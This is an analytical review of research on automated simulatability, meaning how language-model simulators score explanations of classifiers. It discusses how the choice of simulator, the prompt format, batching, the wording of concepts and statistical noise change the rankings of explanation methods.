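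Poché and colleagues write that PCA and SVD rank below both baselines in this comparison, but their table shows PCA above the no-explanation baseline under all three simulators, and SVD above it under Gemini 1.5 Pro. The statement fits their larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, where both methods rank below having no explanation. The difference matters because the no-explanation baseline separates methods that help the simulator from those that hinder it.

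In that larger experiment, the ranking also changed when the simulator stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini's ranking over all settings correlates at only 0.85 with its ranking on the subset, less than it correlates with either Gemini model's ranking. Its rankings on two single datasets, the biographies and the IMDB film reviews, correlate at only about 0.31. Most of this drop comes from the no-explanation baseline, which ranked last on the biographies but second on the film reviews, behind NMF. Without the baseline, the rankings of the five concept methods correlate at 0.80.

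The comparison between simulators did not include either dataset of film reviews, so the high correlations come from the two datasets with more than two classes. The three simulators might agree less on tasks where explanations rarely beat the baseline.

### A replication with four smaller simulators

In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, whose first author is also Poché, repeated and extended the experiment with open-weight simulators, which anyone can download. It based each score on 100 predictions instead of 20 by pooling five samples of texts.

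With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, SAE, ICA and a variant of NMF again ranked above no explanation, while PCA and SVD again ranked near the bottom. SAE ranked first and the NMF variant third, whereas NMF ranked first in the original study. The new simulator may not have caused this change, because the researchers also used different task models and had to alter NMF to handle negative values in those models' internal activity. They warn against drawing conclusions from changes in the rank of individual methods.

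The researchers then added three more simulators, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the top-ranked concept method, attribution method and source of free-text rationales under Qwen-3.5-9B and compared each with its no-explanation baseline, but did not rank every method again. The table shows which differences were statistically significant. Concepts have three results because they were tested in three types of prompt.

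| Simulator | Concepts | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Helped in 3 of 3 | Helped | No clear effect |
| Gemma-4-12B | Helped in 2 of 3 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Phi-4 | Helped in 3 of 3 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hurt in 2 of 3 | Hurt | Hurt |

Under the first three simulators, concepts helped most, but usually by only one to three points, probably because the simulators relied mainly on their own knowledge of the task. Under Llama-3.1-8B, all five differences were negative, so the simulator scored best when it was given the task model's predictions without any explanation. Someone who had used only Llama-3.1-8B would have concluded that explanations make a classifier harder to predict.

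The predictions of Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 agreed 85% of the time, so the three simulators could easily disagree about explanations whose effects are only a few points. Changing the prompt's contents, including whether it had an explanation at all, left 77% to 90% of predictions the same. Replacing the simulator therefore changed about as many predictions as adding an explanation did.

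The way the researchers chose the methods may also have favoured Qwen-3.5-9B. When a simulator scores ten attribution methods that barely differ, the top method probably owes some of its lead to chance, and that part of the lead will not carry over to another simulator. LIME came first of ten under Qwen-3.5-9B, although none of the 45 pairwise differences between methods was significant. Qwen-3.5-9B was then the only simulator to benefit significantly from LIME's explanations. Testing all ten methods under all four simulators would have answered the ranking question directly and shown whether another method suited the other three simulators better.

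### Weaker and stronger simulators

Hong and Roth deliberately chose a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a stronger one, GPT-4.1, for their January 2026 study. The table shows each simulator's average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for each type of explanation, across three models' explanations and seven types of follow-up question.

| Explanation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
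| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.2 | 14.9 |
| Post hoc explanation | 31.5 | 15.6 |

Post hoc explanations scored higher than step-by-step reasoning under both simulators, so the ranking held. But the leads were only 1.3 and 0.7 points, and comparing two nearly equal methods is a weak test. With GPT-4.1 as the simulator, GPT-3.5's step-by-step reasoning even scored slightly higher than its post hoc explanations.

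Explanations improved the stronger simulator, GPT-4.1, half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hong and Roth attribute this to GPT-4.1's higher starting accuracy, which left less room to improve. That accounts for only part of the difference, because explanations also removed a smaller share of GPT-4.1's errors. By their published figures, GPT-3.5 Turbo started at about 39% and explanations removed roughly half of its errors, while GPT-4.1 started at about 52% and they removed just under a third. Since refusals to guess counted as errors, the two simulators may also differ in how much more often they guess when given an explanation.

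The simulator's strength had a larger effect on which questions best revealed the value of an explanation. The next table shows the average gain across all explanations for each type of follow-up question.

| Follow-up question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped word | 38 | 19 |
| Changed premise | 32 | 20 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 31 | 17 |
| Changed quantity | 30 | 20 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 29 | 15 |
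| Written by GPT-3.5 | 28 | 18 |
| Added context | 28 | 2 |

Explanations helped GPT-3.5 Turbo most on questions that swapped a word, by a clear margin. For GPT-4.1, the gain on those questions was about the same as on questions that changed a premise or a quantity. The two simulators differed most on questions with added context, where explanations gave GPT-4.1 almost no gain. GPT-4.1 already predicted 63% of those answers correctly without an explanation, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

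A researcher using GPT-4.1 might therefore drop the added-context questions as uninformative, while one using GPT-3.5 Turbo would have no reason to. In Hong and Roth's user study, people's accuracy rose most on these questions, though only slightly. The simulator's strength can thus affect a ranking indirectly, through the questions researchers keep.

An explanation that helps a weaker simulator can also hurt a stronger one, as happened with the explanations in *Would this change your answer?* that misled only the strong simulators.

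### Prompted and trained simulators on the same explanations

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth's second study, contains the most direct comparison of different kinds of simulator. The task models answered questions about a passage, and the simulators predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini was the main simulator. Hong and Roth also gave explanations from one task model, Llama-3-8B, to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from another developer.

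They then used Pruthi and colleagues' method to train a much smaller student model, Qwen2.5-3B, which was given explanations only during training. The table shows the percentage-point gains in exact matches with Llama-3-8B's answers.

| Explanation | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +17.9 | +15.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
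| That sentence and its key word | +8.9 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| Post hoc explanation | +3.2 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Fluent rewrite of the attribution | +1.7 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Key word alone | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rank all six explanations in the same order, which two random orders would do once in 720 times. However, the second and third explanations are nearly tied under DeepSeek-R1, with a gap smaller than one prediction out of 1,204.

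Two simulators can rank explanations in the same order and still support quite different advice. Step-by-step reasoning has to come from the task model itself, whereas an attribution method can pick out an influential sentence from the outside. Quoting that sentence might be an acceptable substitute when GPT-5-mini is the simulator, because it gives about 70% of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, but with DeepSeek-R1 it gives about 22%.

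The two simulators also reached the same ranking through very different predictions. Their predictions matched exactly on 53% of questions when they were given step-by-step reasoning, and on 14% when they were given the fluent rewrites. Exact matching is a strict measure, because the simulators wrote their answers freely and could phrase the same answer differently. But they also disagreed on the simpler question of whether the task model would call a question unanswerable. With the rewrites, they agreed on this in only 17% of cases, because DeepSeek-R1 predicted "unanswerable" far more often. Either simulator could rank these six explanations, but they would disagree about which individual explanations misled the reader.

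The trained student agreed with them about little besides step-by-step reasoning. Its rank correlation with GPT-5-mini across the six explanations is only 0.09. The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, since five of the student's six gains lie between −1.0 and +0.5 points and their order is probably noise. The disagreement about the influential sentence is harder to dismiss, because that explanation raised GPT-5-mini's score by 17 points and did not raise the student's.

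The top-ranked of Mistral-7B's explanations changed with the simulator. The student gained 4.3 points from post hoc explanations and 3.3 from step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-5-mini gained 2.8 and 18.4 points, respectively. The rank correlation between the two simulators across the six explanations is 0.39.

Hong and Roth calculated a different correlation. For each type of explanation, they tested whether GPT-5-mini and the student gained most from it on the same task models. They report the strongest positive correlation for step-by-step reasoning and describe the correlations for attributions as weaker or negative. Their published gains give the following correlations for the three basic kinds of attribution.

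| Attribution | Rank correlation | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | −0.31 | 6 |
| That sentence and its key word | −0.12 | 6 |
| Key word alone | +0.64 | 6 |

The six points come from three task models, each scored by exact matches and by word overlap. The two scores for a model usually rise and fall together, so there are only about three independent points. Even if all six were independent, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. None of the three correlations comes close, so they cannot show whether the simulators agree or disagree about attributions. They also concern which task model a given type of explanation suits best, whereas choosing between types of explanation requires comparing across the rows of the earlier table.

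### Why training is not the only difference

The change in ranking may not be due to training the simulator, because GPT-5-mini and the student differ in much more than training. The student is a small model from another developer, and it must answer the second question without seeing the task model's first answer, which GPT-5-mini sees. Most importantly, GPT-5-mini sees the explanation when it makes its prediction, while the student must have learned something general from earlier explanations.

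This last difference could explain much of the result by itself. A sentence from the passage may help a reader with another question about that passage but may reveal little about how the task model treats other passages. Hong and Roth interpret the gap similarly, saying that the prompted simulator measures immediate help with a prediction and the student measures whether an explanation is useful to learn from.

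ConSim's simulators are prompted, but like the student they are given explanations only with the learning examples or in the general description, never with the test texts. The gains from explanations were also small with the replication's simulators. This suggests that when a simulator gets the explanation may matter more than whether it is trained, although the tasks and explanations were too different for a firm comparison. A direct test would give the same prompted model the same explanations, before the test texts in one condition and alongside them in another.

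### Size, family and general ability

Comparisons between prompted simulators have similar problems. The simulators can differ in size, family (the line of models from one developer) and general ability, and none of these studies varies one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro come from the same family and generation, so family cannot explain a difference between them. But Pro is both larger and more capable, so the effects of size and ability cannot be separated. The same is true of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, which are also about two years apart. The order of the explanations changed little in both pairs, but the gains halved in the GPT pair. A change of developer cannot explain that, since both GPT models come from OpenAI.

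Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 come from three developers and are broadly similar in size and in how well they predicted the task models. Their similar results are the best evidence that model family matters little, at least for the finding that concepts help slightly and other explanations hardly at all. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also come from different developers, and they produced the same ranking of explanations but gains of different sizes. OpenAI has not published GPT-5-mini's size, so the difference in gains could be due to model size, family or ability.

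Llama-3.1-8B is the most informative case. It is almost the same size as Qwen-3.5-9B, so size can hardly explain why explanations helped one and hurt the other. Age doesn't fully explain it either, because Phi-4 came out only a few months after Llama-3.1-8B and its results agreed with those of the newer models. Of the two remaining factors, model family and ability, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* favours ability, noting that Llama-3.1-8B was the worst of the four at predicting the task models. The researchers did not test a larger or newer Llama model, which would have helped separate the two factors by changing ability within the same family.

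The researchers suggest that one could dismiss Llama-3.1-8B's results as a failure of the simulator, which would make the remaining results much more consistent. But their evidence that the simulator is weak is its low agreement with the task models, and the test uses that same agreement to score explanations. Dropping low-scoring simulators and then noting that the rest agree makes a ranking look more robust than it is. A fairer rule would exclude weak simulators using a separate test of ability, chosen before anyone sees the rankings.

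The replication also recommends using several simulators and reporting the results of each. An average can hide disagreement between them. If three simulators gain 2 points each and one loses 6, the average change is zero, which would suggest that the explanations had no effect.

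## How much does the prompt change the result?

After choosing a simulator, a researcher still has to decide how to word the instructions, how to arrange the material and how many answers to request at once. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* measures the effect of these choices with Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, comparing a reconstruction of the original ConSim prompt with two newer formats. All three use the same texts and stored predictions from the task model, so differences in score come from the prompt.

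Suppose a classifier labels short biographies "nurse" or "teacher", and the explanation consists of two concepts. In the original format, with two learning examples instead of 20, the prompt would look roughly like this:

```
concept_1: ward, clinic, patients
concept_2: classroom, pupils, lesson

Text 1: She runs the clinic at a village school.
Text 2: He teaches anatomy to trainee nurses.

Contributions to text 1: concept_1 ++, concept_2 -
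Contributions to text 2: concept_1 ++, concept_2 -

Text 1: nurse
Text 2: nurse
```

To work out why the classifier called the anatomy teacher a nurse, the simulator has to combine entries from four separate lists. It then receives 20 new texts together and must return 20 numbered answers. The new format puts everything about an example in one place and replaces the symbols with words:

```
Text 2: He teaches anatomy to trainee nurses.
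Label: nurse
Contributions: concept_1 (ward, clinic, patients): highly supportive
               concept_2 (classroom, pupils, lesson): opposed
```

It also asks about one new text at a time, in 20 separate requests.

The researchers compared the two formats on ten types of prompt, which combined five levels of information with either real class names or anonymous labels such as Class_1. The new format scored significantly higher on eight of the ten.

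| Contents besides the task description | Real class names | Anonymous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No clear difference | New higher |
| Concepts for each class | Old higher | New higher |
| Learning examples | New higher | New higher |
| Examples and concepts for each class | New higher | New higher |
| All of these, plus concepts for each example | New higher | New higher |

The scores in the column for real class names suggest which change mattered. In the first row, the formats differ mainly in the number of answers requested at once, and the scores were about the same. In the third row, the new format also places each prediction beside its text, and it scored higher. The second row has no examples to rearrange, only reworded concepts, and the new format scored lower. Placing predictions beside their texts may therefore account for most of the improvement, while the words for importance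 may have lowered scores somewhat. In preliminary tests for ConSim, Poché and colleagues had found that plus and minus signs worked better than numbers or words such as "high" and "low". This explanation is conjecture, because the replication did not test the three changes separately.

Three of the eight improvements occurred with prompts that contained no explanation. One of these prompts had anonymous labels and no examples, so the simulator couldn't learn what Class_1 meant and would be expected to score at chance. A higher score there can't reflect a better understanding of the task model. It may come from the numbering of the anonymous classes, which also differed between the formats.

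### What a correlation of 0.87 allows

Scores under the two formats correlate at 0.87 across matched configurations, which are combinations of dataset, explanation method, prompt type and so on. The researchers conclude that the new format broadly preserves the original behaviour. That is fair for the broad pattern, but the correlation is weak evidence about methods whose scores are close. In this invented example, the new format reverses the order of methods A and B on both datasets:

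| | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset, method A | 80% | 84% |
| Easy dataset, method B | 79% | 85% |
| Hard dataset, method A | 55% | 58% |
| Hard dataset, method B | 54% | 59% |

The two columns still correlate at more than 0.99, because scores differ far more between datasets than between methods. In the replication, the leading concept method beat its rivals by less than two points on average, so a format that favors one method even slightly could matter.

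In the published rankings, sparse autoencoders came first under both formats, but ICA fell from second under the old format to third under the new one, swapping places with the NMF variant. The new format's ranking also covers two more datasets, so the change of format may not have caused the swap.

The effect of the new format varied by dataset. When the researchers compared the formats separately for each dataset, 33 of 60 differences were significant, with the new format scoring higher in 26 and the old format in 7. Scores were significantly higher with the new format for six prompt types on each of the two emotion datasets, but for none on the IMDB film reviews.

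Presentation also affects the scores from trained simulators. Sun and colleagues gave theirs the same highlighted words either marked with symbols inside the text or listed after it. By their published scores, listing the words instead of marking them lowered the BART simulator's score in 17 of 18 cases but raised the BERT simulator's in 11 of 18. The best-scoring type of explanation changed in 4 of 12 comparisons. In one of them, pairs of phrases produced a larger gain than single words when marked in the text (4.2 points versus 1.3) but a smaller one when listed after it (3.5 versus 3.7).

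Rewording the prompt alone can also change how systems rank. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), language models graded other AI systems under five paraphrases of the same instructions. The ranking never changed on dialogue tasks, but the top systems for summarising repeatedly swapped ranks, and the reversals were strongest for factual question answering. A format that gives stable rankings on one task may not do so on another.

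### Twenty answers at once

Asking for 20 answers in one request is cheaper, but each answer may then depend on the others. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had language models grade 2,000 items in random batches of 25, then again in reshuffled batches. Five models about the size of Qwen-3.5-9B or smaller changed 11% to 22% of their decisions when spotting harmful comments or marking students' short answers. The models' overall ability to separate the categories hardly changed. Larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. On an easier task, judging the star rating of a review, under 4% of decisions changed.

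Half of ConSim's test texts are ones that the task model got wrong, and many of those are probably ambiguous, so its items may resemble the harder tasks more than the easy one. A model's earlier answers can also affect its later ones. When Xie and Alanwar replaced a model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7% to 23% of its later decisions changed. In the original ConSim format, an explanation that changed the simulator's first answer could therefore change several later, unrelated answers.

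Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, are more optimistic. They had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets, and six lost less than two points of accuracy when given up to 100 tweets per prompt. Some models even became more accurate at sorting tweets by topic, perhaps because the other tweets showed what the categories looked like. The two studies are compatible because overall accuracy can hold steady while many individual decisions change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A two-point loss is tolerable when sorting tweets, but it is as large as most of the gains from concept explanations in the replication.

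Smaller models seem to lose more accuracy when one prompt asks them to judge several criteria. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging the criteria together instead of separately lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the 3-billion-parameter judge lost more accuracy than the 20-billion-parameter one.

### Word lists or labels

The wording of the concepts also affects the scores. The replication compared the usual word lists with descriptions written by a language model. The lists scored significantly higher in five of the six prompt types that include concepts, and the sixth showed no clear difference.

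Word lists had also beaten o1's labels in ConSim. Those labels were cruder, because o1 only suggested candidate labels with example sentences, and each concept got the label whose sentences activated it most. The wording also affected which concepts looked useful. In GPT-4o-mini's ranking, ICA came second with word lists, ahead of sparse autoencoders and single neurons, but fell to fourth with o1's labels, behind a three-way tie between those two and NMF.

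Word lists may do better than short labels because they keep odd details that a label leaves out. In ConSim's example, Indian names and places counted towards "dentist" in a classifier of occupations, and a model asked to suggest concepts for that classifier might never propose one that covers them. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, rewriting attributions as fluent prose likewise did little to help the simulator. But people may well find a short label easier to use than five loosely related words, and neither ConSim nor its replication tested the wording on people.

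### Telling the simulator to simulate

ConSim's original instructions begin "You are a classifier" and ask for the class of each text. They don't mention another model whose mistakes the simulator should reproduce. To correct this, the replication's third format includes the instruction to "reproduce the classifier's output, even when you would otherwise disagree" and renames the field "Label" to "Model's prediction". It is otherwise the same as the new format.

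The clearer instruction generally lowered the score. The researchers conclude that such framing alone does not bring the simulator closer to the task model, but they don't test why. One possible reason is that the simulator changes some of its answers to imitate the task model's errors without knowing where those errors occur. Suppose it would match the task model on 66 of 100 two-class items by simply classifying them. If it switches 20 answers at random, it will lose about 13 matches and gain about 7.

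Another possible explanation is that text followed by "Label" was common in the simulator's training data, while examples of simulating someone else's classifier were less common. Changing the instruction and the field name separately would test this explanation. Counting the lost matches on items that the task model got right would test the first one. The result comes from one fairly small simulator that answered without step-by-step reasoning, and a stronger model might make better use of the instruction.

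The framed prompt is closer to what Hong and Roth asked of their participants, so it may produce predictions more like people's even though they match the task model less often. Its lower score therefore doesn't make it a worse substitute for people.

### How much to show

Prompts also differ in how much explanation they include. Global explanations state which concepts count for or against each class, and local explanations state which concepts contributed to the prediction for a single learning example. Poché and colleagues found that local explanations did not seem to help GPT-4o-mini when the prompt already included global ones. This is plausible because a simulator told that dental words count towards "dentist" can find those words in an example by itself.

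The finding may not hold for every simulator. In the replication, Gemma-4-12B gained significantly from concepts when it saw learning examples with both global and local explanations, but not when it saw the examples with global explanations only. This is only weak evidence, because two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

Differences in the amount of information also complicate comparisons between types of explanation. In the replication, every concept prompt includes global explanations, which summarise the whole classifier, whereas word attributions and free-text rationales appear only beside individual examples. This summary may account for part of the advantage of concepts. A fairer test would add a similar summary to the attribution prompt, such as a list of the words that most often counted towards each class.

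### Invalid answers, seeds and significance

A simulator sometimes returns an answer that matches none of the classes. The replication excludes these invalid answers and calculates a score only if at least 14 of the 20 answers are valid. If 10 of 14 valid answers are correct, the score is 71%, but it would be 50% if the six invalid answers counted as errors. Fewer than 1% of answers were invalid, so excluding them made little difference overall. The treatment of invalid answers mattered far more in Hong and Roth's study, where many refusals to guess counted as errors.

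Scoring answers with a strict matching rule can also make a model look more sensitive to its prompt than it is. In one example from *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), numbering the answer options instead of lettering them reversed the ranking of four models on a science test. When another language model, rather than a fixed matching rule, judged the answers, scores and rankings were much steadier across 12 prompt templates.

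Random variation is a bigger problem for ConSim-style tests. A seed is a number that determines which texts a test draws, and each seed in the original study yielded 20 predictions. At a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error of such a score is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20) ≈ 0.107

or about 11 points. The replication's scores, each pooled from five of its 50 seeds, have a standard error of about 5 points. Comparing methods on the same texts cancels some of this noise, but leads of one or two points still need many tests to confirm.

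Pooling also changes the win rates that determine the rankings. Suppose one method leads another by 1.5 points on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 8 points across seeds. The better method would win about 57% of comparisons between single seeds, but about 66% of comparisons between groups of five. So a method can have a higher win rate in the replication than in the original even if its lead hasn't grown.

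Ranking seven entries involves 21 pairwise comparisons. Even if all seven were equally good, about one comparison would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The replication therefore uses Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the 21 p-values to be below 0.05/21, the next below 0.05/20, and so on until one fails. Under the new format, 20 differences were significant before the correction and 17 after.

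These tests account for the choice of texts but not the choice of prompt. A method can lead significantly over 50 seeds with one prompt format and still lose with another. Mayne and colleagues calculate their margins of error across five simulators, so the margins also reflect differences between simulators. Researchers could treat prompts the same way by running several reasonable formats and including the variation between them in the margins of error.

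### Choosing the prompt with the highest score

The replication used the higher scores to choose both the new format and the word lists for its later experiments. It warns that higher scores do not necessarily mean better explanations, and reports that its later conclusions also hold for Qwen-3.5-9B with the old format and with labels written by a language model. Without such checks, a researcher could try several prompts and report only the one that favours a preferred method.

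In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from social science with 18 language models and several paraphrased prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Even without any intent to mislead, the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. These tests differ from simulatability scoring, but a researcher who compares explanations can also choose the model and the prompt.

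Choosing the highest-scoring prompt can also make a simulator's predictions less like people's. Suppose people predict a task model correctly on 60% of yes-or-no items, and a simulator scores 62% with one prompt and 75% with another. The simulator must disagree with people on at least 15% of the items with the second prompt, but could disagree on as few as 2% with the first. Measuring the actual disagreement requires human predictions on the same items. A researcher who wants the simulator to stand in for people could collect a few hundred such predictions, choose the prompt that best matches them, and then check the match on new items.

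## Can a simulator score well without using the explanation?

A simulator may score well from its task prior alone, for example by judging a film review itself and ignoring the explanation of the classifier. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raised this problem for human observers, because it is hard to ensure that people predict from the explanation and not from their knowledge of the world. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* extends this argument to language models. Its shortcut hypothesis is that a simulator predicts mainly from its task prior, and that adding an explanation changes its predictions only slightly.

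Poché and colleagues had already suspected this in 2025. When the prompt used real class names, GPT-4o-mini's scores with concept explanations were indistinguishable from its scores without them. They wrote that this suggested the simulator "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts". But they also argued that the main weakness of concept explanations was how researchers put the concepts into words, which would be a problem with the explanations rather than the simulator.

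### Scoring 70% from the class names

In the 2026 replication, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets even with the barest prompt. That prompt contains only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples, predictions from the task model or explanation.

This is more surprising than it looks, because the replication keeps ConSim's balanced sampling, so on average half of the test texts are ones that the task model got wrong. Let *r* be the share of correctly labelled texts on which the simulator matches the task model, and *e* the share of errors on which it does:

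score = ½*r* + ½*e*

A simulator that always gives the true label has *r* = 1 and *e* = 0, so it scores 50%. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, a score of 70% requires *e* to be at least 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which means the simulator reproduced at least 40% of the task model's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions. If *r* is only 0.9, the same score requires it to have reproduced half of the mistakes.

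Two models can make the same mistake because they read an ambiguous text the same way. In one set of biographies, the possible occupations are filmmaker, journalist and photographer. Someone who makes documentaries and sells pictures to newspapers fits all three, but the dataset records only one. If it records "journalist" and the wording suggests "photographer", both models may answer "photographer" and be marked wrong. The researchers chose the occupations in each group partly because the task model often confused them, so such texts are probably common in the test.

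Labeling errors in the dataset have the same effect. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reviews are mislabeled, and a classifier judges these 30 sensibly but misjudges 20 others. It then has 50 recorded errors, 60% of which are labeling errors. A simulator that judged every review sensibly would match the classifier on all of the correct half of a balanced test and 60% of the other half, and score 80%. The replication does not measure how many of the shared errors arose this way.

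If a simulator scores well from class names alone, this does not inflate the simulatability gain, because the gain subtracts the score without the explanation. But a simulator that already has an answer without the explanation may keep it even when the explanation supports a different one.

### Predictions that hardly move

Between 77% and 90% of predictions stayed the same across prompt types, and many of the changes were not improvements. If an explanation changes 10 predictions in 100 and raises the score by 2 points, at most six of those changes can be improvements.

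The clearest case is the IMDB film reviews. Given only the class names, all four simulators matched the true sentiment on more than 90% of the reviews. Across the prompts, they agreed with the task model on between 45% and 53% of the reviews. Even when the prompt included learning examples, about half of which showed the task model giving the wrong label, the simulators kept labelling the sentiment correctly. But this does not prove that they overlooked something useful. If neither the examples nor the explanations show which reviews the task model gets wrong, no strategy can be expected to beat 50% on a balanced two-class test.

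The researchers also compare two explanations of a classifier that sorts biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. The SAE method's first concept for "dentist" includes "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which count towards the class. The first concept from SVD includes "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", which count against it. The SAE concept seems far more sensible, yet Qwen-3.5-9B averaged 71.2% with each method.

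The equal scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because they could mean either that Qwen-3.5-9B ignored both concepts or that neither was very useful. Any language model already associates dentists with teeth, so the sensible concept adds almost nothing to the class name. The odd concept may describe a real quirk of the classifier that rarely determines its predictions.

### Where explanations helped most

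Explanations helped most clearly on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled by emotion. The simulators had to choose between anger, annoyance and neutral, or between admiration, approval and caring. A comment such as "Great, another update that breaks everything" could be angry or merely annoyed, and common sense is not enough to predict which label a particular classifier will choose. A list of words that the classifier associates with anger might make that prediction possible. The classifier has an F1 score of only 0.541 on the full dataset, where 1 would mean that it assigned every label correctly.

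According to the replication, simulators also scored lower on GoEmotions without explanations, which left more room to improve. That cannot be the whole reason, because IMDB scores had at least as much room to improve and stayed near 50%. A likelier reason is that a simulator can be confident about a review's sentiment but not about the boundary between anger and annoyance. But the evidence covers only two groups of emotions and one classifier, so something else about the dataset could be responsible.

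Even on difficult questions, an explanation has to match what the model does next to help a simulator. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations removed about 43% of simulators' errors on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas, even though the dilemmas don't have obvious answers.

### Ignored or uninformative?

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* acknowledges that its evidence does not establish that simulators ignore explanations, since uninformative explanations could also produce the small gains it reports. The researchers lean towards a flaw in the test, because three kinds of explanation produced similarly small gains with three simulators. They think it less likely that each kind failed for a separate reason.

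But the explanations could all have failed because most of the classifiers' recorded errors came from ambiguous or mislabelled texts. No kind of explanation would help much in predicting such errors. The free-text rationales were also at a disadvantage because a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, wrote them for the classifiers, which cannot write. There is little reason to expect another model's justification to reveal why a classifier goes wrong.

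An experiment could distinguish the two readings by giving the simulator an explanation known to be sufficient. Suppose a researcher builds a classifier that labels a biography "teacher" if it mentions a school and "nurse" otherwise, and this rule gives the wrong occupation for 50 of the 100 test biographies. A simulator that ignores the rule and predicts each person's real occupation will score about 50%, while one that follows the rule will score about 100%.

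If the simulator scores near 100% with the sufficient explanation but gains only 2 points from real explanations, the real ones probably contain little that it can use. If its score stays near 50% even with the sufficient explanation, the researcher can ask it separately whether each biography mentions a school. Correct answers would show that it could apply the rule and did not. The sufficient explanation should have the same format as the real ones, since a simulator might follow a plainly worded rule but be unable to use a list of concepts.

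The replication did not include this experiment. The researchers also left out a prompt, supported by the software they used, that shows the simulator which concepts contributed to the prediction on each test text. Such a prompt would leak much of the answer, so it would be useless for ranking methods, but it could show whether concept explanations can affect the simulator's output at all.

### An earlier test with a sufficient explanation

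Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had tried something close to this experiment three years earlier in *ALMANACS*. Their benchmark avoids questions with a correct answer because, they point out, a general calculus lesson would help an observer predict a competent model's answers to calculus questions while revealing nothing about that model. The benchmark instead uses yes-or-no questions about matters such as moral dilemmas, hiring and flattery. In one, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a famous pianist.

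Each scenario has five phrases that can vary, and the test questions include phrases that never appear in the training questions. Mills and colleagues kept the scenarios on which a simple statistical model predicted the answers worst. Hiring was the easiest of the twelve topics to predict for one task model, Flan-Alpaca, and the second hardest for the other, Vicuna. The two models' answers were uncorrelated on many scenarios and moderately or highly correlated on others.

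GPT-4 served as the simulator. For each test question, its prompt contained the ten most similar training questions, the task model's probability of answering yes to each, and, in most conditions, an explanation of each answer. GPT-4 then estimated the task model's probability of answering yes to the test question. The table shows the average error, measured as KL divergence, which is 0 when the estimate is exact and rises as the estimate gets worse.

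| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Free-text rationale | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Words with most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words chosen by Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No explanation method reliably beat giving GPT-4 no explanation. Removing the correct answers had blocked one shortcut, but GPT-4 could still learn from the ten examples. Even without explanations, it did much better than a baseline that always predicted the average answer. That baseline's error was 0.15 for Flan-Alpaca and 0.17 for Vicuna.

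Mills and colleagues checked that GPT-4 could use a good explanation. They replaced the task model with a formula that gave each of the five phrases a score, multiplied the scores by randomly drawn weights and converted the total into a probability. They gave GPT-4 either a rough explanation, which described only roughly which phrases favoured yes and which mattered most, or a full one, which gave the weights and the scores of the phrases in the training questions. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with the rough one and 0.16 with the full one. Always predicting the average would have given an error of 0.41, so GPT-4 did worse than that without an explanation and better with either one.

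A simulator can also use a sufficient explanation and still get the answer wrong. In one published response, GPT-4 looked up the weights, got a total of −1.24 and converted it into a probability of 77.5%. The correct conversion is about 22%. With the rough explanation, it answered 15% on the same question. A low score can therefore result from bad arithmetic as well as from ignoring the explanation, at least for a simulator of that generation.

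GPT-4 was able to use a good explanation, so the real ones in *ALMANACS* were probably uninformative. The published examples support this. One list of important words includes "would", "to" and a question mark, and one of Vicuna's rationales begins with the statement that an AI language model cannot make ethical decisions. The rationales also discuss only the current scenario, so they give little help with a new one.

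The check does not rule out the shortcut hypothesis, because it shows only that GPT-4 was able to use explanations, not that it would use them when it didn't need them. The formula's weights were random, so GPT-4 had no good answer of its own, but it would have one when sorting film reviews. In three published responses to real explanations, GPT-4 reasoned from the task model's earlier answers and never mentioned the explanations.

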